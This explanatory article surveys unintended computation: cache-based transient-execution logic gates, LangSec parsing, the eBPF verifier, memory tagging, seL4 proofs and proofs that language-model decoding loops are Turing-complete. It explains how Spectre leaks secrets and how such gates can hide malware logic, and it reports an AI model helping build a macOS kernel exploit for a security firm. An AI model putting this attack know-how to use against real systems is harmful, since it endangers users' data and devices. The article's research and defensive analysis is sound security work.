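When a program reaches a branch and the data that decides it hasn't arrived yet, the processor saves time by predicting the outcome and carrying on. If the prediction was wrong, it throws away the results and starts again from the branch. The documented state of the machine, meaning its registers and memory, then looks as if the discarded instructions had never run.

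However, the discarded work can leave traces in undocumented parts of the processor, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes. One of these parts is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. In the Spectre attack, disclosed in January 2018, a wrong prediction can make even a program without bugs briefly read a secret and use it to choose which piece of data to load next. The processor discards the secret, but the loaded data remains in the cache. An attacker can then time how long each piece takes to load, identify the one in the cache, and work out the secret.

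Spectre uses the cache to transmit data. In *Computing with Time*, Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues (2021) used it to perform computations. In their scheme, a memory location stands for 1 if the cache holds a copy of it and 0 if not. To read the value, a program times how long the location takes to load, and a time under about 100 processor cycles means 1. Reading also puts a copy in the cache, so it changes a 0 to a 1.

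An AND gate depends on timing. The program deliberately causes an error, and the processor briefly continues with the next few instructions before discarding them. These instructions load an output location, but the processor must load two inputs first to work out its address. If both inputs are in the cache, the processor reaches the output in time and copies it into the cache. If either input is missing from the cache, the processor discards the instructions before it reaches the output. The processor never executes an AND instruction, and pausing the program in a debugger to inspect the computation destroys the result.

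The later magazine version of *Computing with Time* reports that gates of this kind were correct at least 93 percent of the time, and that another design based on branch prediction was correct more than 99.999 percent of the time. Evtyushkin and colleagues tested a long computation, SHA-1, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. One wrong bit along the way makes the fingerprint wrong. They repeated gates so that correct results would outvote errors, and got the right answer in all ten runs, but each run took about 26 minutes. About 42 percent of the intermediate results passed through ordinary memory, where an observer could see them.

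Other researchers soon improved the reliability and speed. *Optimization and Amplification of Cache Side Channel Signals* (2023) describes NAND and NOR gates, either of which is enough to build any circuit. A direct XOR gate was less reliable. Wang, Brown and Wahby (2023), in *The ghost is the machine*, showed that the idea doesn't depend on one Intel feature and also works on ARM processors, which are used in most phones. Katzman, Kosasih and colleagues (2023), in *The Gates of Time*, cut the time for the SHA-1 computation to under a second.

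Flexo, a system presented in *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024), then made these machines much easier to program. It represents each bit with two cache locations that should always have opposite values. Inverting a bit, which had been slow and awkward, only requires swapping the two. If they have the same value, the machine has made an error and can repeat that step. On one processor, repeating steps raised the accuracy of a large circuit from 0.3 percent to 99.9 percent but made it about 300 times slower.

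| Work | Time for the same SHA-1 task | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Evtyushkin and colleagues, 2021 | about 26 minutes | 10 of 10 runs |
| Katzman and colleagues, 2023 | 0.92 seconds | 95.1% |
| Flexo, 2024 | 0.04 to 0.06 seconds | 97.8% to 99.8% |

The tests used different processors and measurement methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the task became about 30,000 times faster in three years.

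*Transient Architectural Execution* (Wang, Brown and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that removes the main remaining limits of earlier machines, which were fixed circuits that handled a few bits at a time and could not branch or look up data at a computed address. In the brief period before the processor discards its work, the method copies values from the processor's hidden state into ordinary registers, runs normal instructions on them, and copies the results back. It ran AES, a standard encryption method, 543 times faster than Flexo, with 96.05 percent accuracy. Most of that gain probably comes from using the processor's built-in AES instructions, and Wang and colleagues note that this hides the computation less well.

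Unlike Spectre, these machines don't give a program access to anything new. Someone must already be able to run code on the computer to use them, and they serve mainly to hide what that code does. Evtyushkin and colleagues demonstrated this with malware that stayed inactive until a network message containing a secret value arrived, then decrypted itself. The 2024 paper on Flexo concedes in a footnote that calling such code a weird machine is arguably an abuse of the term. Strictly, the unplanned computer is the processor's undocumented machinery, and the code is a program for it.

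Evtyushkin and colleagues expected analysts to find these effects very hard to emulate, because manufacturers publish little about the hardware. Researchers have since started to try, and presented an emulator called *WeMu* at a security conference in February 2026.

### How long the machines went unnoticed

In each of these cases, the part was in wide use for decades before anyone published a way to compute with it.

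| Part | In use since | Computation published |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of x86 code | 1978 | 2007, with simpler versions from 1997 |
| ELF tables | late 1980s | 2013 |
| x86 page faults | 1985 | 2013 |
| JBIG2 corrections | late 1990s | 2021 |
| Prediction and caches in PC processors | mid-1990s | 2018 as a leak, 2021 as logic gates |

These gaps don't measure how hard the machines were to find, since for much of that time few people were looking. The machines may also have been discovered before anything was published about them. NSO had no reason to tell anyone about its JBIG2 computer, and the public knows about it because Citizen Lab obtained a copy.

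University researchers published most of the general results, but they often built on hackers' work. Shapiro and colleagues write that hackers had discussed programs made of data since at least the early 2000s, and that hackers wrote two of the most detailed guides to how ELF files behave at run time. The manufacturers and standards bodies that designed these parts did not publish any of the five discoveries.

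Finding and using such machines has also required less skill over time. Shacham used a program to search for code fragments, and Cobbler's users don't have to write relocation entries by hand. Before Flexo, experts had to design every circuit in the processor's cache by hand. Flexo's compiler accepts ordinary C code, and its version of one round of AES took 214 lines. In the Flexo tests, a Skylake processor finished the SHA-1 task in 45 milliseconds. Intel introduced the Skylake design in 2015, six years before Evtyushkin and colleagues published the first of these gates.

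## Designing software so that inputs cannot program it

The JBIG2 decoder in the FORCEDENTRY attack checked each drawing command just before carrying it out, but the attackers had already corrupted the record it used for the check. In *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus call a program that scatters its checks among its actions a "shotgun parser", and consider this the most dangerous pattern in programming. They helped develop an alternative called language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

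A designer who follows LangSec treats the set of valid inputs as a language and writes down its grammar. A separate piece of code, the recogniser, checks the whole input against the grammar before the rest of the program acts on any of it. Ideally, a tool generates the recogniser from the grammar, because handwritten ones often accept invalid inputs.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

Some languages are much harder to recognise than others. The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked them in the 1950s by the kind of rules that produce them, and each level corresponds to a type of machine that can recognise its languages. The table splits Chomsky's context-free level in two because one guarantee holds for only part of it. Most of the example formats come from *Seventy Years of Parsing*, by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith.

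| Level | Machine needed | Example | Can a program always tell whether an input is valid? | Can a program always tell whether two grammars accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite-state machine | web addresses | yes | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | finite-state machine with one stack | JSON, a text format for exchanging data | yes | yes |
| Other context-free | the same, but able to try several possibilities at once | texts that read the same backwards | yes | no |
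| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input | PNG images | yes | no |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | programs that eventually halt | no | no |

The last column matters whenever two programs read the same message. A web certificate, for example, is used to confirm a site's identity. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a certificate that listed an attacker's site, two banks, and a symbol that stands for any site. The OpenSSL library read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. An authority that read certificates as OpenSSL did could have approved this one for the attacker's site without realizing that browsers would accept it for the banks. Researchers found more than 20 previously unknown flaws by comparing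 how different programs read certificates.

LangSec recommends input formats that are regular or deterministic context-free languages. It also rejects Postel's law, an old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because programs that tolerate errors in different ways interpret the same message differently.

Many real formats, including PNG, ZIP, ELF and internet packets, fall outside the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy that LangSec recommends because they use length fields. A PNG file, for example, consists of blocks, and each block has a length field that must match its contents. In a toy version of this rule, "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can express such a rule when blocks can be any length. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy describes real formats poorly. They also discuss newer classes of grammar, including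 one that handles length fields and lets a program check an input in linear time.

A recogniser can tell whether an input is valid, but knowing that an input is valid isn't enough to predict what it will make the program do. For example, a program can check that a recursive query in the database language SQL is grammatical, even though no general method can predict what every such query will do. Sassaman and colleagues sometimes confuse the two problems, as when they say that checking SQL queries became hopeless once the language gained recursion and with it Turing completeness. Lucas and colleagues separate them for PDF files, where checking the grammar of an embedded script is feasible but checking that it will run without errors is undecidable.

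A recogniser would also have failed to stop Cobbler, the compiler that turned ELF tables into programs, because every entry in its tables was well-formed. LangSec's practical advice for databases avoids this problem by restricting the inputs an application accepts. An application that looks up people by number only needs to accept digits, and no string of digits can change the search condition.

### Least power and programs that always halt

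LangSec treats computational power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, championed a similar idea in web design, called the rule of least power. It advises people to choose the least powerful language that can do the job, partly because other software can then analyse what they write.

One way to follow this advice is to use a language in which every program halts, such as the configuration language Dhall. These languages typically allow repetition only up to a limit fixed in advance, such as the length of a list.

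A language in which every program halts has to leave out some useful programs, including its own interpreter, which would always halt because every program it runs does. Suppose the language could express this interpreter as a program *u* that takes the text of a program *p* and an input *x* and returns the number that *p* would produce on *x*. It could then also express a program *d* that takes *p* and returns *u*(*p*, *p*) + 1. Given its own text, *d* would have to return its own result plus 1, which is impossible.

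A guarantee that a program halts may also not help someone who needs to be sure that no input will ever produce a particular output. For example, a program might take a number *n*, simulate a fixed Turing machine for *n* steps, and print 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The program always finishes, but determining whether any *n* makes it print 1 means determining whether the Turing machine ever halts, which no general method can do.

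### The eBPF verifier

The eBPF system lets users change how the kernel, the core of an operating system, behaves by loading programs into it rather than replacing it (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024). These programs run with the kernel's powers, so a faulty one could crash the computer or leak anything in its memory. A component called the verifier therefore checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks one of its many safety rules (eBPF Docs, *Verifier*).

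The verifier works through the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values each register could hold. Suppose a register holds a number from 10 to 30, and the program tests whether it is greater than 20. The verifier then checks one path with the range 10 to 20 and another with the range 21 to 30. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives an example in which the verifier lets a network program read the 13th and 14th bytes of a packet because the program has first checked that the packet contains at least 14 bytes.

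The verifier also rejects programs that might never finish, that read memory they haven't written to, or that perform forbidden arithmetic on addresses. It limits which kernel functions each type of program may call, and a network filter and a debugging tool can have completely different lists.

By Rice's theorem, no verifier can be right about every program, so one that never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. For years, Linux's verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, noted that this ban worked but ruled out many useful programs. Programmers got around it by having the compiler repeat a loop's body as many times as needed, but this quickly used up the limit of about 4,000 instructions. Linux developers then gradually relaxed the rules.

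| Linux version | Change |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | the maximum program length rises from about 4,000 instructions to 1 million |
| 5.3 | programs may loop if the verifier can establish that the loop ends |
| 5.15 | programs may set a timer that runs more code later |
| 5.17 | a kernel function repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times, without the verifier having to check every round |
| 6.4 | a new kind of loop needs only two checks, however many rounds it runs |

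Starovoitov's *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (2019), the patch that introduced loops, made the verifier simulate every iteration. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, a loop with 100 iterations of 20 instructions each could use up a few thousand instructions of the verifier's limit of one million. Later changes greatly reduced the work of checking long loops.

Isovalent, a company that builds software with eBPF, used timers to run the Game of Life in the kernel. Each run computes one generation, sets a two-second timer to start the next run, and stops. Every run finishes, as the verifier requires, but the game can continue indefinitely. Isovalent concluded that eBPF is Turing-complete, which is reasonable under the usual assumption of unlimited memory.

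The verifier still serves its purpose. Each run must release the processor promptly and stay within permitted memory, and a program that restarts every two seconds can do both. Linux developers made eBPF more expressive while keeping the limits on what its programs are allowed to do.

Bugs in the verifier are a more serious problem. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general version of the same situation. A flaw, CVE-2023-2163, made it wrongly skip some paths and accept unsafe code, which let a program read and write kernel memory at will. The engineering site sysdesign-wiki cites this flaw and another from 2024 in connection with attacks on the kernel through eBPF. In 2019, one developer had warned Starovoitov that the verifier was already so complex that "it's very easy to miss issues".

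### Limiting what a program can reach

A sandbox restricts what a program can do through the operating system, whatever input the program receives, so its designer doesn't need to know what an attacker could compute inside it. The FORCEDENTRY attackers needed an extra stage to escape from a sandbox.

A program has to keep the authority its job requires. A mail program has to read mail, so someone who takes control of it can read mail too, however strong the sandbox is. Daniel Bernstein separated the parts of the mail server *qmail* from one another, but he considered the standard advice to give every program the least possible privilege, at least as people understood it, a distraction. Sassaman and colleagues would keep the advice and extend it to computing power.

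A sandbox also depends on the software that enforces it. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to remove every restriction at once.

### Stopping a program that enters a weird state

Software usually can't detect that it has entered a weird state, but hardware can sometimes detect the step that leads there. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes such a system, built into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. When a program reserves a small block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag, and later requests to use that memory must carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so if a program writes past the end of a block, the tags don't match. The hardware then stops the write, and the operating system can shut the program down.

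The system also changes a block's tag when the program reuses the memory for something else, so an old address no longer works. Arm, whose processor designs Apple builds on, published an earlier version of memory tagging in 2019. One of its modes reported errors only after a delay, during which an attacker could act. Apple made every check immediate and added measures to keep the tags secret, including one that limits leaks through Spectre without eliminating them.

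Apple's team of attackers tested the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to adapt real attacks from earlier years to the new protection and could not rebuild any of them, even after substituting new bugs. The design still misses some errors, because the tag matches even when a program writes to the wrong place within a single block. Dullien's linked-list server would have this weakness if it reserved all its cells as one block, since its misreading started only one cell too late.

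In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel that works despite this protection, which Apple had also built into the M5 chip for Macs. The attack uses two bugs and changes only data, and it gives an ordinary user full control of the Mac. Calif found the bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, while human experts contributed most to getting past the new protection. According to ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), by May 23 Apple had fixed a related error in code that the kernel trusts to write to protected memory.

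This attack doesn't contradict Apple's results, which mainly concerned spyware that breaks into iPhones. Calif's attacker must already be able to run programs on the Mac. But Apple said it aimed to make such attacks far more expensive, and a small team with an AI model built this one in only about a week.

### What a proof of correctness covers

The strongest assurance available is a mathematical proof that software does exactly what its specification says. seL4, a small operating system kernel, has a computer-checked proof of this kind. According to the seL4 project, the kernel's code behaves as specified "and nothing more". Further proofs show that programs running on seL4 can't alter one another's data without authorisation, so the kernel can provide a very strong sandbox if users configure it correctly.

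The project reports no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This comparison is unusually informative because both kinds of code belong to the same project, although the unverified code also handles some of the most awkward hardware details.

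The proof depends on assumptions that the project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing, so it does not rule out attacks such as Spectre, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring delays.

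The proof also doesn't apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Dullien's proof for the flat-array server covers one flipped bit, because its model includes an attacker who can flip one. Neither proof is stronger in every respect, since each covers the events in its own model.

Proofs can also help when code comes from an untrusted source. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula proposed that the supplier of a program send a proof that the program obeys a safety policy. The proof may be hard to construct, but the recipient can check it quickly and doesn't have to trust the supplier. In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) argued that people misunderstand what such a proof guarantees.

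Suppose the policy requires a register to hold a valid address at a certain point in a program. One program might go straight to that point, while another might carry out an unrelated computation first. The same proof could fit both, a problem that Vanegue calls proof aliasing. If the policy doesn't cover the extra computation, an attacker may be able to use it as a weird machine without invalidating the proof.

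Vanegue considers an ideal system in which each proof fits only one program, so even a harmless change that made the program faster would need a new proof. A later version of proof-carrying code allows fewer hidden steps because its rules also specify what each instruction must leave unchanged. It can still fail if its model omits something that the real machine does.

Vanegue's argument shows why "this program satisfies the policy" is a much weaker claim than "this program does nothing else". The seL4 proof supports the stronger claim, but only for the machine in its model. Vanegue presents no working attack and acknowledges that proof-carrying code never promised to rule out additional behaviour, so the argument doesn't show that proof-carrying code fails at its original task.

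### Why designers add power back

All of these methods have drawbacks, though they don't always make software slower. Lucas and colleagues mention a domain-name server and an unzip program that used a strict parsing tool called Nail and could outperform comparable programs. The greater drawback of a strict recogniser is that it rejects input that competing products accept. Several web servers, for example, implemented a security protocol incorrectly so that they would work with Internet Explorer. A server that followed the standard strictly might have lost visitors who used that browser.

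Memory tagging uses chip area and memory and slows the processor, so Apple uses it only for smaller blocks and protects larger ones in software. A proof takes expert labour and covers only certain versions of a program. The seL4 project lists its multicore version as unverified, so customers who use that version give up some of the assurance.

Restrictions on expressive power are especially hard to maintain, because users notice missing features but rarely notice the attacks that the restrictions prevent. SQL gained recursion, Excel gained LAMBDA, and PDF gained JavaScript. In 2011 Sassaman and colleagues complained that HTML5 was Turing-complete, unlike its predecessor. Isovalent demonstrated that eBPF is Turing-complete to answer sceptics who thought it couldn't handle complex network protocols, presenting as a strength what LangSec regards as a danger. Isovalent still uses Envoy, an ordinary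 program outside the kernel, for much of its complex network processing, because Envoy has a long record of working well.

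## Language models as universal computers

A language model predicts one token at a time, and the software around it adds each prediction to the text and runs the model again. This loop provides repetition and the text provides storage, which are much of what made spreadsheets and card games universal. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proved that such a loop can carry out any computation, even with an untrained model.

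This result is compatible with two other papers from 2026 that seem to contradict it, because the three make different assumptions about the software around the model. One of the two shows that a common way of handling long texts makes a language model no more powerful than a finite-state machine. The other shows that, under certain conditions, no single transformer (the type of neural network behind almost all current language models) is Turing-complete.

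### Text as memory

In normal use, a model reads the most recent text that fits in its context window, and anything older drops out. A Turing machine has to be able to return to what it wrote earlier, so Lewandowski and colleagues use a different loop. The model reads the beginning of the text and appends its output to the end, and the window then moves forward by one symbol. The model therefore eventually reads everything it has written, even when the text is much longer than the window.

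This loop is a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963 as a variation on Post's tag systems. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string and deletes the first two, whereas the Lag systems in this proof read the first two symbols and delete only the first.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had already worked out, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, how a Lag system can imitate a Turing machine. This is hard because a Turing machine's head moves in both directions, while a Lag system reads only the front of its string. Suppose the string's letters are *abcd*, with the letter at the head's position capitalized. To move the head left, each step copies the first letter to the end of the string, as a capital if the second letter is a capital and in lower case otherwise. It then deletes the original.

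| String | First two symbols | Symbol added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| abCd | a, b | a |
| bCda | b, C | B |
| CdaB | C, d | c |
| daBc | d, a | d |
| aBcd | | |

After four steps, the string is back in its original order, and the head has moved from *c* to *b*.

Moving right is much slower. Each step combines a symbol with its right-hand neighbour, so information can only travel left. But the string is effectively a circle, so a marker can reach the next position on the right by travelling left almost all the way round. Schuurmans and colleagues use a fast marker that circles the string and a slow marker that moves one place each time the fast one passes it. When the slow marker reaches the position to the right of the starting point, a third marker travels round the string and fixes the head there.

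With *n* symbols in the string, the Lag system takes 2*n* steps to simulate one step of the Turing machine if the head moves left, but *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* if it moves right. For a string of 1,000 symbols, a left move takes 2,000 steps and a right move takes nearly a billion. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reports that earlier constructions that keep the number of bits in a transformer constant also needed impractically long chains of reasoning, because the work for each step of the Turing machine grew with the amount of memory in use. The paper presents a much faster construction.

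### Checking 1,857 rules

Lewandowski and colleagues built a universal Lag system by translating a small universal Turing machine, designed by Neary and Woods, that has 15 states and two symbols. The resulting Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. (The 2024 version had 2,027 rules over 262 symbols.) It has many more symbols than the Turing machine because each of its symbols combines several pieces of information. For example, one symbol might mean that a square contains a 1, that the head is on that square, and that the machine is in its third state.

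Each rule specifies what to add to the string when a particular pair of symbols is at the front. All but 14 rules add a single symbol. Those 14 apply when the head runs off the end of the tape, and they add a blank square and a new end marker, which makes the string one symbol longer. The system needs these rules to be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that if every rule adds just one symbol, the string never changes length and the system is only a linear bounded automaton, a machine whose tape is limited in proportion to its input.

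Lewandowski and colleagues then had to show that a real language model can apply the rules. They used one of Meta's Llama 4 models, which anyone can download. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put the full list of rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before other text. An automated search improved the prompt's wording, using feedback about which rules the model got wrong. At every step, the model receives this prompt and the two symbols at the front of the string, and answers with one or two symbols followed by a stop signal.

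Only 1,857 pairs of symbols can come up, so the researchers could test every one, and the model got them all right. They also fixed the random seeds and had the software always choose the most probable token, so the model always gives the same answer for the same pair. If every step is correct, the whole computation is correct, however long it runs. The system prompt never changes. To run a different program, a user writes a different starting string, as with Turing's universal machine.

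The researchers had done the same with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google withdrew that model, so others could no longer check the result.

The proof requires the model to choose correctly at every step. In the 2024 construction, a single move to the right in a string of 1,000 symbols takes about a billion steps, so a model that chose wrongly once in a million steps would make about 1,000 errors during that move. The software therefore has to remove the randomness that chatbots normally use to vary their answers.

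The model also does very little. It only has to find the right rule in the prompt and copy that rule's output. Schuurmans and colleagues showed that it could be replaced by a 4-gram model, a much older and simpler kind of language model that looks up which words tend to follow the last three. In the same loop, a printed table with 1,857 lines would be just as universal as Llama 4, so the result is stronger evidence about the loop than about the model.

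### Untrained models and the codebook

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks, whose settings were still random. Such a network can't follow a prompt, so the researchers looked for a codebook that would make it apply the rules.

The codebook represents each symbol as a list of numbers. The untrained network takes the lists for two symbols and produces a new list, which the software rounds to the nearest entry in the codebook. That entry should be the symbol the rule requires. The researchers trained only the two networks on either side of the untrained one, which translate symbols into lists and back, and used all 1,857 rules in every training update.

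They tried three designs for the network in the middle.

| Design | How it handles a sequence of symbols |
|---|---|
| Attention network | combines the symbols using eight attention units, as in a transformer |
| Recurrent network | updates a running state after each symbol |
| Meta network | adjusts the settings of a simple inner network after each symbol, and resets them for the next sequence |

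Each design worked above a minimum network size, which differed between designs. The researchers tested 30 random starting points. With lists of 64 numbers, every run found a working codebook within the limit of 20,000 adjustments, and some needed only about 1,000. These networks are tiny compared with modern language models.

Putnam's rock "ran" a program only because somebody had put the whole computation into the labels, and the codebook raises the question of whether the researchers did the same. The codebook is finite and they fixed it in advance, so it can't contain the steps of an unlimited computation. It also translates symbols one at a time, while the rules depend on pairs. In the *abcd* example, *b* becomes *B* or stays *b* depending on the symbol after it. Translating *b* alone can't determine which, so the untrained network has to combine the two symbols.

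Still, the result depends heavily on the codebook, which has 64 numbers for each of 249 symbols, or nearly 16,000 adjustable values. The researchers tuned these values using the correct output of every rule, in effect writing the table of rules into the codebook. The random network provides a fixed way of mixing two lists of numbers, and the success of three different designs suggests that many ways of mixing would work. Training an ordinary language model normally also sets the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so these models are untrained only in the middle, where the network mixes the lists.

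The codebook is probably best seen as part of a program for a very awkward computer. On that view, the experiment shows that random networks have great expressive power, since expressive power includes computations that are extremely hard to set up. It doesn't show that a random network computes anything interesting before someone has set it up to do so.

### What training adds

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but isn't the source of its expressive power. A trained model accepts instructions in English, while an untrained one needs a specially learned codebook. In *Language Models and Computation*, a talk summary, Schuurmans (2025) similarly wrote that combining formal and informal computation in one model gives people new ways to get the behaviour they want but doesn't change what is computable.

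This is a useful way to think about training. Later training, which teaches models to follow instructions or to reason before answering, also makes them easier to program, because users don't have to search as hard for the right prompt. But "expressive power" here means what the model can do inside a particular loop with unlimited memory, where a lookup table can do just as much.

Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that when a language model fails at planning or mathematics, the prompt can in principle be blamed, because some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for most tests of language models. In the proof, the string contains the program, and outside code stores the string and moves the window along it, whereas a typical test requires the model to answer within one window and without that code. Even if some string makes the loop solve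 a problem, there may be no prompt that makes the model solve it in a single reply. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resources a computation needs limit what people can get from a model in practice.

### One fixed system or a growing family

Cui and colleagues object to a different group of proofs. A deployed system uses the same transformer, decoding rule and context manager for every input. Many papers that claim to prove transformers Turing-complete instead let the context window grow with the length of the task, or let the network calculate with more and more digits, so their proofs describe a growing family of transformers rather than a single fixed one.

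Results about growing families of models help estimate how large a model a task requires, but they don't show that any one model is universal. Cui and colleagues found that every proof they classed as growing relied on a longer context window, and only two of those proofs kept the number of digits constant.

They then kept the transformer fixed and asked what it could do with different context managers. They considered only simple ones, which can add tokens to the end of a text or take them from the front but can't run programs of their own. Without this restriction, the question would be trivial, because a context manager that can run Python code makes the whole system Turing-complete even if the transformer is useless.

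In one common method, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier text when the window is nearly full. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have commands for this. Cui and colleagues proved that a system which handles long inputs only by summarising them can recognise only regular languages, the kind a finite-state machine can recognise.

Such a system can't check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, for much the same reason that a finite-state machine can't match brackets. Some different first texts must leave the window in the same state, and the system then can't tell which one it has read. It also can't check the addition of binary numbers of arbitrary length.

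However, a finite-state machine of this size has far more states than a simple one such as a turnstile. A window of 100,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10^500,000 possible contents. The window's limit is most likely to matter when a task needs an exact record of something too long to fit, such as listing every difference between two enormous files.

Another method moves the window through the text, adding one token at the end and removing one from the front at each step, so the text keeps its original length. Cui and colleagues proved that this gives exactly the power of a linear bounded automaton, which can compare two texts of any length. For half of the proof, they designed a small transformer that reads two tokens at a time and can follow any rule that turns two tokens into one. It has a separate slot for every possible pair, so it too is essentially a lookup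 table.

| What the context manager does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| replaces older text with a summary | at most what a finite-state machine can |
| adds one token and removes one at each step | exactly what a linear bounded automaton can |
| removes one token at each step but can add two | anything computable |
| lets the model read and write a separate memory | anything computable |

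The last two results come from earlier work by Schuurmans and others. The second and third rows differ in the ability to add an extra token. Cui and colleagues conclude that the context manager affects what a system can compute more than the transformer does.

### A single transformer and an agent

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on the context window, so their transformer can read a text of any length all at once. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked whether one such model could match a given Turing machine on every input for which the machine halts.

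A transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits can't do even arithmetic correctly for inputs of every length. Transformers combine information from different tokens by computing weighted averages, an operation called attention. As the text gets longer, the weights of individual tokens can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the numbers that represent each token's position start to repeat. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each extra 1 changes the correct answer, but Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed model can't get the right answer for every length.

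Unlimited digits would prevent the rounding, but each token's influence would still shrink as the text grew. Qiao and colleagues proved that for a transformer with *L* layers and a text of *n* tokens, changing any one token other than the last can alter the output by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1)/*n*. With two layers, this limit becomes 500 times smaller as the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. But in arithmetic, changing a single digit can change the answer no matter how long the expression is. If the model has to score the correct token above the others by some fixed margin, it will fail once the expression is long enough.

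Software that always picks the most probable token doesn't need a margin, because any lead is enough. Qiao and colleagues have a weaker result for this case. They assume that training sets the model's parameters partly at random, along a continuous range, and that the model may solve each problem in only a limited number of ways. Under these assumptions, the probability of getting a model that always matches a machine for arithmetic is zero. Somebody might still be able to build such a model by choosing its parameters by hand. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited digits could be Turing-complete without these conditions.

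They then showed that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers represent numbers with a fixed number of digits. The agent has a memory, one transformer that decides what to do next, and another that carries out the decision. Simple tools pass text between them, write results to memory and check whether to stop. The agent runs in a loop, and each round carries out one step of a Turing machine. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and a single transformer with a suitable prompt can play both roles. The design of the transformers depends on the machine they imitate, but if that machine is universal, one agent can run every program.

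Qiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations each. In one condition, a language model had to solve each problem in a single reply, which could include its reasoning. In the other, the model chose the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool wrote it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback.

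On problems with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 points higher with Qwen3 8B and 35 points higher with GLM-4.5-Air. On short problems, its accuracy was sometimes the same or lower, because each extra call to the model was another chance to make a mistake. With GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 over the whole test, while failures to finish or to use the required format rose from 11 to 90.

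The experiment supports the practical case for working in small steps, but it doesn't test the theorem. An expression with 30 operations fits easily in a modern context window, so the limits on very long inputs hardly apply. The models were also much weaker than the best ones available when the paper appeared.

### Where the power comes from

Lewandowski and colleagues' system is universal, unlike Qiao and colleagues' single transformer, even though its models also calculate with a fixed number of digits. The difference is that Llama 4 receives only its prompt and two symbols at each step, so its attention never has to cover a growing text. The surrounding code stores the rest of the string and moves the two-symbol window.

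| System | What the model reads at each step | Where the system keeps long texts | Turing-complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowski and colleagues' loop | a fixed prompt and two symbols | a string outside the model | yes |
| Cui and colleagues' system with summaries | one window | nowhere, once it has summarised them | no |
| Qiao and colleagues' single transformer | the entire text | in the model's input | no, under their conditions |
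| Qiao and colleagues' agent | text from memory or from a tool | a separate memory | yes |

The universal loop is therefore a very simple agent in Qiao and colleagues' sense, and its moving window is a context manager in Cui and colleagues' sense. All three papers are consistent with the view that a fixed model becomes universal when other software gives it a memory that can grow and a way to work through that memory in small pieces. Ordinary chatbots don't go back to the start of a long conversation and read it two symbols at a time. Lewandowski and colleagues call universality "intrinsic" to how language models produce text, which is true only if the string and the moving window count as part of that process.

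Researchers also disagree about whether the context window is part of the model. In *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), the blog post that inspired Cui and colleagues' paper, Hessameddin Akhlaghpour initially argued that a transformer is just a finite-state machine because its window is limited. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this argument because the same network can in principle process a text of any length, even if it does so badly. By that standard, the window is a limit that developers impose, but Cui and colleagues treat it as part of the system because every model in use has one.

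Akhlaghpour also thinks that calculating with more digits is like adding memory to a laptop, which wouldn't stop a machine from being Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues count a model that calculates with more digits as a different model. Their view seems better for language models. Extra memory doesn't change the answers a laptop has already given, but extra digits could reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens and so change a model's response to a short text it had already handled.

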